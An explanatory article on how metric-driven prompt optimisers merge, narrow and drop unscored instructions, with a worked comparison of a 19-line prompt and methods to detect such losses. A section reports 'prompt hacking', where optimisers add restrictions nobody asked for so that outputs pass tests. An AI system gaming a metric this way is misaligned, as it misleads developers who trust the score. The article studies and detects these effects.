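# How metric-driven prompt optimisation merges, reorders and drops instructions, and how to detect it

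## What a prompt optimiser does and what its score leaves out

A prompt is the text a language model receives along with a user's input. It describes the task and usually how the output should look. A prompt optimiser is a program that automatically rewrites this text by proposing new versions, trying them on a set of examples and keeping the version with the best score. Developers use optimisers because a change of wording can greatly change a model's accuracy, and finding good wording by hand is slow. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, changed only the prompts of GPT-4.1 Mini and raised its score from 38 to 69 on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers need facts from more than one document.

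A prompt in a working product, though, usually contains instructions that the score doesn't measure, and the optimiser may rewrite those too.

### What a deployed prompt contains

Take an invented travel agency with an assistant on its website. The assistant's prompt might have these lines:

- Answer questions about our flights and hotels from the attached documents.
- Reply with one JSON object and nothing else, with the keys "answer" and "sources". (JSON is a text format that other programs can read.)
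- Be polite and use plain English.
- Give every price with its currency.
- Never promise a refund.
- If the trip crosses a border, remind the customer to check the visa rules.

A benchmark would test the opening line by asking a question with a known answer and comparing the response. The other lines are there for reasons outside the benchmark. The JSON line is needed because the website's code parses the object and shows an error page if it finds anything else. The refund line may be there because a customer once held the agency to a promise. The visa line concerns a minority of customers, but it may matter more to them than the flight time. Nobody wrote these reasons into the prompt, so a person or program rewriting it has to guess which lines the business depends on.

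Each line holds one or more requirements. A requirement is something the output must or must not do, and is small enough to check by itself. The target metric is the number the optimiser tries to raise, and an unscored requirement is one that this metric does not measure. The visa reminder is also a conditional requirement, because it applies only to some inputs.

Real prompts look much like this one. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) write that prompts usually include an output schema, a length limit, and instructions to cite sources and to decline to answer when the context gives no support. They observe that the target metric typically scores only one thing, most often whether the answer is correct. Expert-written prompts often have whole sections for exceptions and output format. PromptAgent, an optimiser from before 2025, was designed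 to imitate them, according to *A Systematic Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization Techniques* (Ramnath, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

Research benchmarks tend to start from much shorter prompts than the travel agency's. One of Agrawal and colleagues' starting prompts is a single sentence that names the input fields and the output field. It has no refund rule or similar instruction for an optimiser to drop, so the published gains are weak evidence about what would happen to the travel agency's prompt.

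### The objective, and what is missing from it

Ramnath and colleagues write the goal of prompt optimisation as a formula, and so do Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. The two versions differ only in detail. With the letters of the survey and the plain average of the earlier paper, it reads:

$$\rho^{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{\rho \in V}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y)\in D} f\big(M_{\text{task}}(\rho \oplus x),\ y\big)$$

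Here:

- $\rho$ is a candidate prompt, and $V$ is the set of all texts that could serve as one.
- $D$ is the development set, the examples on which the optimiser tries its candidates, and $|D|$ is their number.
- $x$ is the input of one example, and $y$ is whatever the scoring needs, usually the correct answer.
- $\rho \oplus x$ is the prompt joined to the input.
- $M_{\text{task}}$ is the task model, the language model that carries out the prompt, so $M_{\text{task}}(\rho \oplus x)$ is its output.
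- $f$ is the target metric, which turns an output into a number, often between 0 and 1.
- $\arg\max$ picks the prompt with the highest average, and $\rho^{\text{opt}}$ is that prompt.

The formula has no term for the refund rule. Suppose the agency has 200 development questions. With the original prompt, the model gets 160 right and adds the visa reminder wherever it belongs. With a rewritten prompt, it gets 162 right but never adds the reminder. The optimiser selects the rewrite because its average is 0.81 and the original's is 0.80. If both prompts had got 160 right, the formula would rank them equally.

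The score also leaves out the original prompt. The search starts there, but no term rewards a candidate for staying close to it. Agrawal and colleagues add one constraint to their version, a cap on how many times the optimiser may run and score the system. This limits the cost of the search but doesn't protect any line of the prompt.

Breaking an unscored requirement can still lower the score if it also spoils an answer that $f$ does score. How often this happens depends on how strictly the scoring code parses the reply. If the code searches for a JSON object and ignores everything around it, a chatty paragraph before the object doesn't lower the score, although the agency's website would fail on it. Requirements that rarely apply may also go untested. Even if the metric checks for the visa reminder, that check has no effect on the average when no question in $D$ involves a trip abroad.

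Some methods build safety or other goals into the objective, but Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* that most put the task-specific metric first.

### One round of a generic optimiser

No program can compute this maximum exactly because there are too many possible texts to try, so optimisers search by trial and error. In outline, they start with one or more prompts, score them, derive new candidates from the better ones, and repeat until the budget runs out or the score stops rising. One round with the travel agency's prompt might go like this.

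1. **Run.** The task model answers 20 development questions under the current prompt.
2. **Score.** The metric compares the answers with the correct ones. 14 are right.
3. **Critique.** A language model receives the six failures and writes a diagnosis: in four of them the reply gave the baggage allowance of the wrong fare class.
4. **Rewrite.** The proposer, which is the language model that writes new prompts, receives the current prompt and the diagnosis. It returns a complete new prompt, now with a paragraph on fare classes.
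5. **Select.** The task model answers the same 20 questions under the new prompt and gets 17 right. The new version goes through.

In the fourth step, the proposer was asked to fix fare classes, but it outputs the entire prompt, so it also had to write out the refund rule and the visa line again. It may have copied them, or it may equally have merged "be polite" and "use plain English" into "be professional", moved the visa line under a heading about baggage, or left it out. The diagnosis had nothing to do with those lines, and the selection step compares only the scores, 17 and 14.

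Some older optimisers, such as GrIPS, had an explicit delete operation. GrIPS edited prompts phrase by phrase by adding, deleting, paraphrasing or swapping, so a log of its edits could show every deletion. When a proposer rewrites the whole prompt, it deletes an instruction by leaving it out, with no explicit delete step. Cui and colleagues name AELP and SCULPT as methods that edit only selected sections of a long prompt.

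### The optimisers in use

Much current prompt optimisation uses DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs out of language-model calls. Its selection guide, *Optimizers*, covers about a dozen tools, including COPRO, MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA. GEPA and SIMBA arrived with version 3 and are now generally considered the strongest, according to Manning's book chapter *Optimizing prompt instructions*. MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, also ships its own GEPA prompt optimiser. Earlier methods such as APE, OPRO and ProTeGi are mainly of historical interest, though most of the ideas below come from them.

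**COPRO** is the simplest of the four to follow. By default, the proposer writes nine alternatives to the original instruction, and COPRO scores all ten on the development set. It then gives the proposer the ten best attempts so far, with their scores, and asks for ten more. After three rounds in all, COPRO selects the instruction with the highest score. DSPy's source code shows that the later requests include earlier instructions and their scores but no outputs, and that the request for the final batch omits the original instruction if ten rewrites have outscored it.

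**MIPROv2** writes all its candidate instructions before the search begins. According to DSPy, the proposer works from a summary of the data, a summary of the program's code, some worked examples and a randomly chosen tip such as "be concise". A statistical model then learns which combination of instructions and worked examples does best from trials scored on 35 examples each by default. MIPROv2 selects the combination that scores highest on the full validation set. In the original 2024 paper, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues noted the drawback that the scores are used only to choose among fixed proposals, not to improve them. The search therefore cannot restore a line that is missing from every candidate.

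**GEPA** includes the critique step. The proposer receives the current instruction and the inputs, outputs and written feedback from a few examples (three by default), then returns a new instruction. If the score on those examples rises, GEPA adds the candidate to a pool and scores it on a validation set. It chooses the next prompt to rewrite by weighted random selection from the candidates that do best on at least one validation example, so that the search doesn't keep rewriting the same prompt. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

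Two of GEPA's settings affect unscored requirements. The written feedback comes from the metric, and if the metric returns only a number, the proposer receives just a sentence stating that number. By default, according to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, examples with a full score are also left out of the batch sent to the proposer. A reply with the right fare but no visa reminder has a full score, so the proposer would never receive it. Comet's *GEPA optimizer*, the documentation for another product that includes GEPA, instead describes this setting as skipping whole candidates with a full score. The installed version's behaviour is worth checking, also because GEPA changes between releases. Future AGI's *DSPy Optimizers Explained in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, mentions changes to it in DSPy 3.4.1.

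Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues introduced **TextGrad** in 2024, and Han and Kim still included it in their 2026 comparison. It uses one language model call to criticise the output, another to work out how the prompt should change in response, and a third to rewrite the prompt. The experiments on prompts in the *TextGrad* paper ran twelve such rounds with three examples each, and kept a rewrite only if it did better than the previous round's prompt on separate validation examples.

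SIMBA, the newest alternative to GEPA in DSPy, looks for inputs on which the program does badly and adds a rule or a worked example for them. Adding to an instruction should preserve more of its existing lines than replacing it would, but a new rule can still contradict an old one.

LangWatch, a vendor of testing software, warns that COPRO, MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA also change tool descriptions in DSPy's standard agent program, which lets a model call outside tools, because the program includes those descriptions in its instructions. Developers may not expect this. If the agency has written "make a booking only after the customer confirms" into the description of its booking tool, an optimiser could rewrite that line too.

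A one-shot rewriter, by contrast, takes a prompt and returns a new one in a single pass, without running either. Ramnath and colleagues describe BPO and FIPO, language models of 7 to 13 billion parameters (small by current standards) trained in advance to improve prompts. That training fixes in their weights what counts as a better prompt, and the agency's questions and metric have no effect on it. A loop like GEPA's would reject a rewrite that halved the accuracy, but a one-shot rewriter has no such check. It also has no score pulling the text towards one narrow measure, so when it loses a line, the cause is how it learned to rewrite prompts.

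The developer should keep the old prompt, whichever tool they use. DSPy makes this easy because its optimisers work on a copy of the program.

### Text and behaviour

After any rewrite, a reviewer can check whether a requirement's text is still in the prompt and whether the outputs still meet the requirement. Either can be true without the other, so there are four possible outcomes. The examples are again invented.

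| Text | Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The visa line is still in the prompt, and a reply about a trip to Hanoi ends with the reminder. |
| Kept | Lost | The visa line is still there, but a new line asks for one-sentence answers, and the reply gives only the flight time. |
| Lost | Kept | "Be polite" has gone, and the replies are as polite as before because the model is polite anyway. |
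| Lost | Lost | The currency line has gone, and a reply quotes a fare of "420". |

A developer who only compares the two prompts will worry about the politeness and miss the problem with the visa reminder. Reading the outputs will catch that problem, but only if the test questions include a trip abroad.

An instruction can stay in the prompt after optimisation and still be followed less often. In Han and Kim's preregistered test, the optimised prompt kept the key phrase of a requirement in 61 of 63 cases. In 27 of those 61, the outputs broke the requirement more often than before, largely because longer replies hit a length cap before any answer appeared.

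An optimiser can also keep part of an instruction and drop the rest. One of the starting prompts of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, for an object-counting task, included instructions to think step by step and to put the answer on the last line of the response, after the word "Answer". The optimised prompt raised accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9%. It replaced "think step by step" with detailed advice on listing and adding up the items. It kept the answer format but required only that the final answer be "clearly indicated" in that format, not that it be on the last line. A search for the word "Answer" would miss this change. The metric checked whether the final number in the response was correct, so a reply with the right number followed by a closing remark on a new line could score full marks, but a program that reads only the last line would find no answer.

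## Comparing an optimised prompt with its original, line by line

To catch a change like the missing "last line", a reviewer has to split both prompts into single requirements, match the old ones with the new ones by meaning, and label what happened to each. A diff program, which marks every line that differs between two files, is little help here because a proposer may rephrase every line, and the program then marks them all, including the harmless ones.

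### Splitting, matching and labelling

Splitting the prompt into requirements comes first because one line often holds several. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, used GPT-4o to split published prompts this way. In a prompt for product descriptions, one sentence sets a minimum of 500 characters and a preferred minimum of 1,000. It became two requirements, which makes sense because a 700-character text meets only the first. A travel prompt was split less strictly, with "friendly, casual, and enthusiastic about travel" kept as a single requirement. If a rewrite kept "friendly" but lost "casual", a reviewer would struggle to label that requirement.

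For each requirement, it helps to note when it applies, which part of the output it covers, any number it contains, and how strict it is ("must" or "preferably"), because a rewrite can change one of these details while keeping the line's topic. It also helps to note why the line is there, if anyone remembers, since the reason is probably not on record. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) cites a study in which practitioners left 78% of their prompt changes undocumented.

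For each requirement in the original prompt, the reviewer looks for the line in the optimised prompt that would make a model obey it. Several of these requirements may now share one line, and a single requirement may be split between two places. The reviewer then goes through the optimised prompt in the same way to find requirements the original lacks.

The labels, with examples from the invented travel agency, are these:

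| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Same requirement, nearly the same words | "Give every price with its currency" becomes "Always give prices with their currency". |
| Reworded | Same requirement, different words | "Never promise a refund" becomes "Do not commit the agency to returning money". |
| Narrowed | The new line requires less, or applies in fewer cases | The visa reminder now applies only to trips outside Europe. |
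| Dropped | No new line requires it | The visa reminder is gone. |
| Merged | It shares a line with another requirement | "Give prices with their currency and never promise a refund." |
| Moved | It stands elsewhere in the prompt | The JSON line goes from second place to last. |
| Added | No old line required it | "Answer in one sentence." |

Each requirement in the original prompt gets exactly one label from "kept" to "dropped", depending on how much of it remains. Unless it was dropped, it can also be labelled "merged" or "moved" to show where the text went. If a new line is stricter than the old one, the old requirement counts as "kept" or "reworded" and the extra restriction counts as "added".

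### The study behind the worked example

Yang and colleagues studied what models do when a prompt leaves out requirements, using three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they took 200 inputs from an existing dataset and set aside half for the final test.

They then drew up 60 requirements, 20 for each task. About a third came from prompts that Anthropic, Google and others had published. GPT-4o generated the rest, either by listing ways an output might fail or by identifying faults in smaller models' outputs. The researchers kept a generated requirement if at least one of three annotators thought it important. Conditional requirements make up 40% of the final list. The requirements are plausible, but no business depended on them.

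The researchers built an automatic check for each requirement. Some checks are short Python programs, and in the others a language model follows a written plan to judge whether an output meets the requirement. A person reviewed 1,095 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 95.6%. The researchers told the model to count a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply, so a conditional requirement can score well because it rarely applies.

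For the experiment with optimisers, Yang and colleagues wrote prompts that listed 19 of a task's 20 requirements in random order under a one-line description of the task. They chose Llama 3.3 70B as the task model because it is weaker at following instructions. In an appendix, they print one of the code-explanation prompts before and after optimisation.

### Nineteen lines become fourteen

The original prompt has 19 lines of requirements and the optimised one has 14. On average, 75.4% of outputs meet a given requirement with the original prompt and 86.7% with the optimised one. However, 75.4% is also the average for all the unoptimised code prompts, so it may not be this prompt's own score. None of the original lines appears word for word in the optimised prompt, so a diff program would mark them all as changed.

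The table below shows the labels for the pair. The label column omits "moved" because the old and new line numbers show which lines moved.

| Old line | Requirement, shortened | New line | Label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain the purpose of the code | 2 | Reworded, merged | "Purpose" is now "main objective" |
| 2 | Explain when its features are beneficial or efficient | 2 | Reworded, merged | "Explain" is now "highlight" |
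| 3 | Use analogies and examples | 3 | Kept | "Especially for complex concepts" is new |
| 4 | Don't describe components or operations that aren't in the code | None | Dropped | |
| 5 | Check for side effects and state changes, and explain them | 6 | Narrowed | Identifying them is enough |
| 6 | Give a precise, step-by-step execution order that matches the code | 5 | Reworded | "Aligns with the code" is gone |
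| 7 | Break down the code's functionality | 4 | Reworded | The breakdown is now by component |
| 8 | Explain any technical jargon | 8 | Reworded | Simplifying a term will also do |
| 9 | Cover how to verify the setup, if applicable | 9 | Kept | |
| 10 | Identify and explain variables and data structures | 7 | Kept, merged | |
| 11 | Define the scope without assuming specific use cases | None | Dropped | |
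| 12 | Make the explanation accessible to people who know little about coding | 7 | Narrowed, merged | Now attached to the variables |
| 13 | Describe any error handling accurately and explain how it works | 10 | Reworded, merged | "Accurately" is gone |
| 14 | Address edge cases that the code tests | 10 | Narrowed, merged | Now attached to error handling |
| 15 | Use no more than 500 words | 14 | Kept | |
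| 16 | Show how to use a function, class or constant "imported from the code" | 13 | Narrowed | "Imported" is gone |
| 17 | Detect and describe dependencies | 11 | Narrowed | Identifying them is enough |
| 18 | Discuss applications and implications | 12 | Kept | |
| 19 | Begin with a high-level summary | 1 | Kept | |

On this reading, the optimised prompt keeps 12 of the 19 requirements intact, narrows five and drops two. Some of these labels are debatable. For example, a stricter reader might also count line 2 as narrowed, because a model can highlight a scenario without explaining it.

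The three merges had different effects. Joining the purpose of the code to its benefits was harmless, since the new line still requires both. The accessibility requirement used to cover the whole explanation, but now it is part of the line about variables. The line about jargon preserves some of it by ending with a reminder to keep the explanation accessible. However, the new prompt still allows an explanation that uses simple words and explains the variables well but describes the execution order in a way a beginner can't follow.

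Merging edge cases with error handling has a less obvious effect. The new line requires a description of any error-handling mechanisms and how they manage errors and edge cases, so if the code has no such mechanisms, there is nothing to describe. One of the sample inputs that the researchers showed their annotators is a unit test, a short program that checks another program. It confirms that the software raises an error when someone picks a reserved name, so it tests an edge case but handles no errors itself. Under the old prompt, the explanation had to address the edge case, but under the new one it can skip it. A reviewer who only looked for the words "edge cases" would find them in the new prompt and miss the change.

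The loss of "imported" is harder to judge because the original wording is ambiguous, and only the person who wrote it could say what it meant. It may refer to something the snippet imports from a library, or to something other programs could import from the snippet. The change hardly matters under the second reading, but under the first, an example that uses a function defined in the snippet itself now passes when it would have failed before.

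Several of the lost wordings kept the explanation to what is actually in the code. One dropped line forbade describing absent components, and the other forbade assumptions about how people use the code. The lost phrases "accurately" and "aligns with the code" served a similar purpose. Meanwhile, the task line changed from "Explain the code snippet" to a request for a "detailed explanation", so the prompt now asks for more detail with fewer reminders to stick to the code. This is one prompt, and the pattern could be chance. But a reviewer who checks the losses one by one might accept each one, so it's worth reading the list of lost wordings as a whole.

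The word "detailed" is also in tension with the 500-word limit, which the optimiser kept. The optimiser gave each of the 14 lines a number and a bold title, such as "Setup Verification", which the original didn't have.

Moving the lines did no harm here, because the researchers had shuffled the original list and its order had no purpose. The optimiser put the summary first and the word limit last. It also reversed three neighbouring lines, so the breakdown of the code now comes before the execution order and the side effects. This is arguably an improvement. In a real product, a developer may have put a line first or last on purpose, so the move is worth checking more closely.

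The paper doesn't report separate scores for the two dropped requirements, so we can infer little about them from the rise to 86.7%. In an average over 20 requirements, a single requirement going from always met to never met would lower the score by only five points. Yang and colleagues share their requirements and checks, so someone could rerun both prompts and score the dropped requirements separately.

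It is also unclear which optimiser wrote the new prompt. The researchers call it a COPRO prompt in the caption, but in the main text they attribute prompts of this kind to COPRO-R, their own variant. This matters because COPRO-R's score includes a check for every requirement, while COPRO used only a language model's general rating of each output. If COPRO-R wrote the prompt, it dropped two lines whose requirements still counted towards its score.

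### Length, repetition and prompt hacking

An optimised prompt can lose a line and stay about the same length, so comparing lengths may not reveal the omission. COPRO-R's versions of the code prompts averaged 337 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 342 for the originals, because the optimiser had also made the other lines longer.

Other optimisers make prompts much longer. Yang and colleagues also tried OpenAI's prompt optimiser, a one-shot rewriter, and their travel prompts grew from 299 tokens to 1,233 on average. Growth like this gives a reviewer many additions to check.

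Singhal and colleagues at the company Distyl AI measured such growth when they compared several optimisers, including their own, PrefPO. In PrefPO, a language model reads the outputs of two prompts, picks the better set, explains why, and then rewrites the prompt that lost. They tested it on nine reasoning tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard and on 148 requests from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit. GPT-4o had failed each of the 148 requests at least once in 20 attempts. Each optimiser rewrote each request separately.

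They also tried a variant called PrefPO-Minimal. It differs in one instruction to the proposer, which tells it to make minimal changes and not to add things ad hoc. These are the averages for the IFEval requests:

| | TextGrad | PrefPO | PrefPO-Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length compared with the original | 14.7 times | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Word overlap with the original (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
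| Requests for which all 20 test replies passed | 84.5% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| Prompts flagged for hacking | 86% | 37% | 31% |

The extra text sometimes doesn't improve the pass rate. One request was for a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop, with a fixed question as its last line. TextGrad's version of the prompt has 4,002 characters and PrefPO-Minimal's has 302, and the replies to both passed every time. TextGrad's version also bans quotation marks, apostrophes, contractions, accented letters and titles, none of which the person had asked to avoid.

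The figure of 14.7 doesn't apply to a long production prompt. Many IFEval requests are only a sentence or two, so adding even a short list of rules multiplies their length.

On the reasoning tasks, the problem was repetition. Singhal and colleagues measured it with trigrams, normally runs of three words, and found that 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive, against 1.4% in PrefPO's. Some of that 34% may come from worked examples, since MIPROv2 could include up to eight and examples in a fixed layout repeat the same words. Repeated instructions are a bigger problem for a reviewer, because a requirement stated in three places can be changed in one and left alone in the other two, which then contradict it.

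The last row of the table concerns what Singhal and colleagues call prompt hacking, which means adding restrictions that nobody asked for so that the output is more likely to pass the test. In one example, the original prompt asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. Presumably the model sometimes miscounts, and aiming for 65 leaves a margin. A reply of 65 sentences still meets the original request, but the new prompt forbids other acceptable lengths, such as 52. This loss doesn't affect the score, because the test only checks that there are at least 50 sentences.

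Singhal and colleagues advise readers to look at the differences between optimisers rather than the absolute rates. They had one language model, GPT-4.1, judge every prompt three times and took the majority verdict. It also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimiser had changed. One of these asked for startup ideas for developing regions and specified a reply in English.

The differences have a problem too, because the prompts differ in length. The judge had to go through each prompt line by line, and a longer prompt gives it more lines to object to. Suppose, crudely, that every stretch of text as long as the original has the same 12.8% chance of a false alarm. A prompt $L$ times as long would then draw at least one with probability

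$$1 - (1 - 0.128)^{L}$$

For the average lengths in the table, this assumption gives expected flag rates of 26% for PrefPO-Minimal, 47% for PrefPO and 87% for TextGrad, even if none of them hacked anything. The judge flagged 31%, 37% and 86%. The assumption is certainly too simple, and the change from 50 sentences to 65 is a real hack. But we can't tell from the flag rates alone how much of the gap is due to hacking and how much to length.

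No person checked the hacking verdicts. Singhal et al. did ask 16 colleagues to rate the prompts for readability, quality of specification and ease of maintenance, but only for ten of the requests. The raters preferred PrefPO's prompts, giving them 3.5 points out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.6. Agreement between raters was low, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The case for minimal edits doesn't depend on the judge. Text that stays closer to the original is easier to compare with it, and one additional instruction more than halved the growth in length. With that instruction, the pass rate fell from 82.4% to 75.7%, although the margins of error (six to seven points either way) overlap. A word overlap of 0.42 still leaves a lot of changed text to read, and none of these measures can show whether a particular line of the original survived.

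### Automating the match

Checking 19 lines by hand takes perhaps half an hour. Automating the comparison would save time, since an optimiser may propose dozens of candidates and a production prompt may have a hundred requirements, but each of the three obvious ways to do it misses something.

The simplest method is phrase search. The reviewer picks a key phrase for each requirement, and a program looks for it in the new prompt. Han and Kim used this method to count surviving requirements, and they note that it can't detect weakened or contradicted wording. In the code prompt, the search would correctly report both dropped lines, because "scope" and "not present" are missing from the new version. But it would miss all five narrowed requirements, because "side effects", "minimal coding knowledge", "edge cases", "function, class, or constant" and "dependencies" are still there. It would also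 raise a false alarm over "break down", because the new line has "decompose" and the title "Code Breakdown". The results depend on which phrases the reviewer picks; searching for "imported", for example, would have caught the change to the usage example. Phrase search works best for text that has to be exact, such as the JSON keys in the travel agency's prompt.

Text similarity copes better with rewording. A type of model called an embedding model turns each line into a list of numbers, so that lines with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists $u$ and $v$ are is their cosine similarity:

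$$\operatorname{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors means that only their direction matters, and a value of 1 means they point the same way. A program can compare each old line with every new line, report the closest match, and flag the old line if that match scores below a threshold.

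The threshold is hard to choose. Yang and colleagues used 0.9 to remove near-duplicates while they drew up their requirements. Their final travel list still has one requirement to ask users for details such as their interests, and another to ask about preferences they haven't given. These are nearly the same, so the filter must have scored them at 0.9 or less. A reviewer who used the same threshold would get false alarms for lines that an optimiser had only reworded. A lower threshold would miss small but important changes. For example, an embedding model will probably place "at least 50 sentences" close to "exactly 65 sentences", because they cover the same topic in almost the same words. Merging also lowers similarity scores, because a line with two requirements resembles each of them less than a separate line would. Similarity is therefore more useful for suggesting which lines belong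 together than for deciding whether they match.

The third way is to give a language model the old line and the whole new prompt, and ask whether the new prompt still implies the old line. In principle this can catch the narrowed requirements, since a human reviewer would ask the same question. It won't catch prompt hacking, because a requirement of exactly 65 sentences implies at least 50, and the model would correctly answer yes. The reviewer also needs to ask whether the matching new line requires anything that the old line didn't. The two answers together give the label.

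| Does the new prompt require everything the old line did? | Does the new line require anything more? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Kept or reworded |
| Yes | Yes | Kept or reworded, with a restriction added |
| Only in part | No | Narrowed |
| Only in part | Yes | Narrowed, with a restriction added |
| No matching line | Does not apply | Dropped |

A model may also read the new prompt too generously. For example, it could treat "explain the given code" as already implying that components absent from the code should be left out, because any correct explanation would leave them out. That reading is fair, but the developer may have written the original line because some outputs had included such components. The reviewer can make such answers less likely by requiring the model to quote the new line it relies on and to look for an output that would satisfy the new prompt but break the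 old requirement. For the edge cases, that output is an explanation of the unit test that never mentions the reserved name.

The 95.6% agreement in Yang and colleagues' study is weak evidence of how well this would work, because their checks judged outputs rather than prompts and had first been refined on training examples. The 12.8% of untouched requests that Singhal and colleagues' judge flagged is a better guide. A reviewer can measure the same kind of error by having the model compare the original prompt with itself. It should label every line "kept", and any other label is a mistake. Deleting a single word, such as "imported", from a copy of the prompt then tests whether the model notices a small loss.

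## Why instructions that earn no score get lost

Comparing two prompts line by line shows which requirements an optimiser lost, but not why. Whether a line survives depends largely on its effect on the target metric, which is the average score with the line in the prompt minus the average score without it. A line with no effect can disappear by accident without changing the score. If a line has a negative effect, deleting it raises the average score. The optimiser can drop even a line with a positive effect if the development examples happen not to show the difference.

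### What a line is worth

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMPO*, describe an optimiser that estimates this value for each part of a prompt. Instead of marking the task model's own replies, PMPO takes the correct reply from the dataset and calculates how likely the task model was to produce it. For an input $x$ and a correct reply $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss under prompt $\rho$ is

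$$\mathcal{L}(x, y, \rho) = -\sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid y_{<i},\, x,\, \rho)$$

Here $P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, \rho)$ is the probability the model assigns to the next correct token $y_i$, given the prompt $\rho$, the input $x$ and the earlier part of the reply $y_{<i}$. A low loss means the model would probably give the correct reply. PMPO averages the loss over a batch of examples to get $\mathcal{L}(\rho)$.

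A language model then splits the prompt into segments. PMPO replaces each segment in turn with a placeholder, which gives a masked prompt $\rho^{-j}$, and measures the change:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_j = \mathcal{L}(\rho^{-j}) - \mathcal{L}(\rho)$$

If removing segment $j$ raises the loss, the difference is positive and the segment helps. A negative difference means the segment is redundant or harmful. Zhao and colleagues take a difference near zero to mean that the segment has a negligible effect on the model's behaviour.

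Masking measures an instruction's value only if the correct replies show the behaviour it asks for. Suppose the travel agency's dataset gives short facts as correct replies, such as "23 kg" for a baggage question. Masking the refund line will hardly change the probability of "23 kg", so the line's value is about zero. The JSON line may do even worse. A model told to reply with a JSON object gives a bare "23 kg" a low probability, so masking that line would lower the loss. The line that keeps the website working would then be scored as the most harmful in the prompt. If the dataset instead held complete replies that the agency had approved, with the JSON keys, the currency and the visa reminder in place, the same calculation would give the lines that ask for them positive values.

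PMPO passes this analysis to the proposer, along with advice to remove redundancy, simplify complex instructions and merge overlapping rules. A segment with a value near zero is an obvious candidate for removal. Masking one segment at a time can also mislead. If two lines require JSON, masking either one changes nothing because the other remains, so both seem worthless. A proposer that removed both would break the output format.

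Most optimisers never calculate the value of a single line, which matters only through its effect on the whole prompt's score.

### Lines that disappear by chance

If a line is worth nothing to the score, selection neither removes it nor protects it. Its survival depends on whether the proposer happens to copy it. Suppose each accepted rewrite drops the line with probability $q$. The chance that it survives $n$ rewrites is

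$$(1 - q)^n$$

If each rewrite had a 5% chance (an invented rate) of dropping any given line that doesn't affect the score, about 60% of such lines would survive ten rewrites, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. The travel agency's prompt has five lines besides the one about answering questions. If none of them affects the score and each disappears independently, the chance that all five survive is about 8%.

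The loss also tends to be permanent, because the next rewrite starts from a prompt without the line and the score gives the proposer no reason to restore it. GEPA can go back to an older candidate that still has the line, but only because that candidate scored well on something else.

The 5% rate is unlikely to stay constant, because optimisers change more of the prompt at first. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracked an optimiser working on five-section prompts. The optimiser's first rewrite changed 4.3 sections on average, and its second and third changed 1.3. From the second round on, it also received a report on which examples its last edit had fixed or broken, but the report doesn't seem to explain the smaller edits. In a small comparison on one legal dataset, second-round rewrites changed 1.6 sections without the report and 2.0 with it.

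Suppose a line has the 5% risk of being lost only when its section changes, and later rewrites continue to change 1.3 sections each. Its chance of surviving ten rewrites is then about 85% instead of 60%. The first rewrite accounts for more than a quarter of the total risk, so it makes sense to check that one most carefully.

None of this gives the true value of $q$. The closest evidence on repeated rewriting comes from circuit design. *AnalogAgent* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed a prompt through 30 attempts to design a circuit that compares two voltages. After each attempt, a simulator tested the design, and the results went into the next prompt. The prompt shrank from 4,100 tokens to 2,400 by the tenth attempt and 1,400 by the thirtieth, an average loss of 3.6% per attempt, with a faster rate at the start.

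The first prompt had the simulator's warnings about particular points in the circuit and a record of the methods it had tried before giving up. By the tenth attempt, general rules about transistor voltages had replaced much of this, and by the thirtieth the only remaining symptom was a Python error. Bao and colleagues call this context attrition. They designed their own system to prevent it, so they had a reason to choose a striking case. The lost text was also mostly diagnostic information rather than instructions, and it would have helped with the task. Still, the case shows that repeated rewriting can remove even useful details when nothing checks that they are still there.

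A similar loss happens in chat systems. A language model can only process a limited amount of text, so the system replaces a long conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) introduced ConPACT, a test of whether a user's side constraints survive the summary and whether the model still follows them. Some of the constraints were already in the conversations, and the researchers inserted others. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the summaries kept only 17% of user constraints on average, while a separate step that extracted and pinned the constraints preserved most of them.

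Compaction involves no target metric, so selection can't be why it loses instructions. A prompt optimiser doesn't have to shorten the text as a summariser does, so its proposer probably drops far fewer lines per rewrite. Summaries seem to leave constraints out more often than they reverse them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), a language model checked summaries against 269 constraints that people had confirmed were still in force, and found that the summaries contradicted only three.

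It can be hard to tell from a single run whether an instruction was dropped by chance. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), researchers took a grammar-correction prompt that listed 25 categories of error and optimised it separately for four task models. The optimiser kept the list for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-8B, replaced it with two narrow rules for GPT-4.1-mini, and turned it into a plain-language list for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers suggest that the categories still help Qwen3-8B because it is a small model, but this doesn't explain why the optimiser kept them for Claude. With only one optimised prompt per model, the differences could easily be due to chance.

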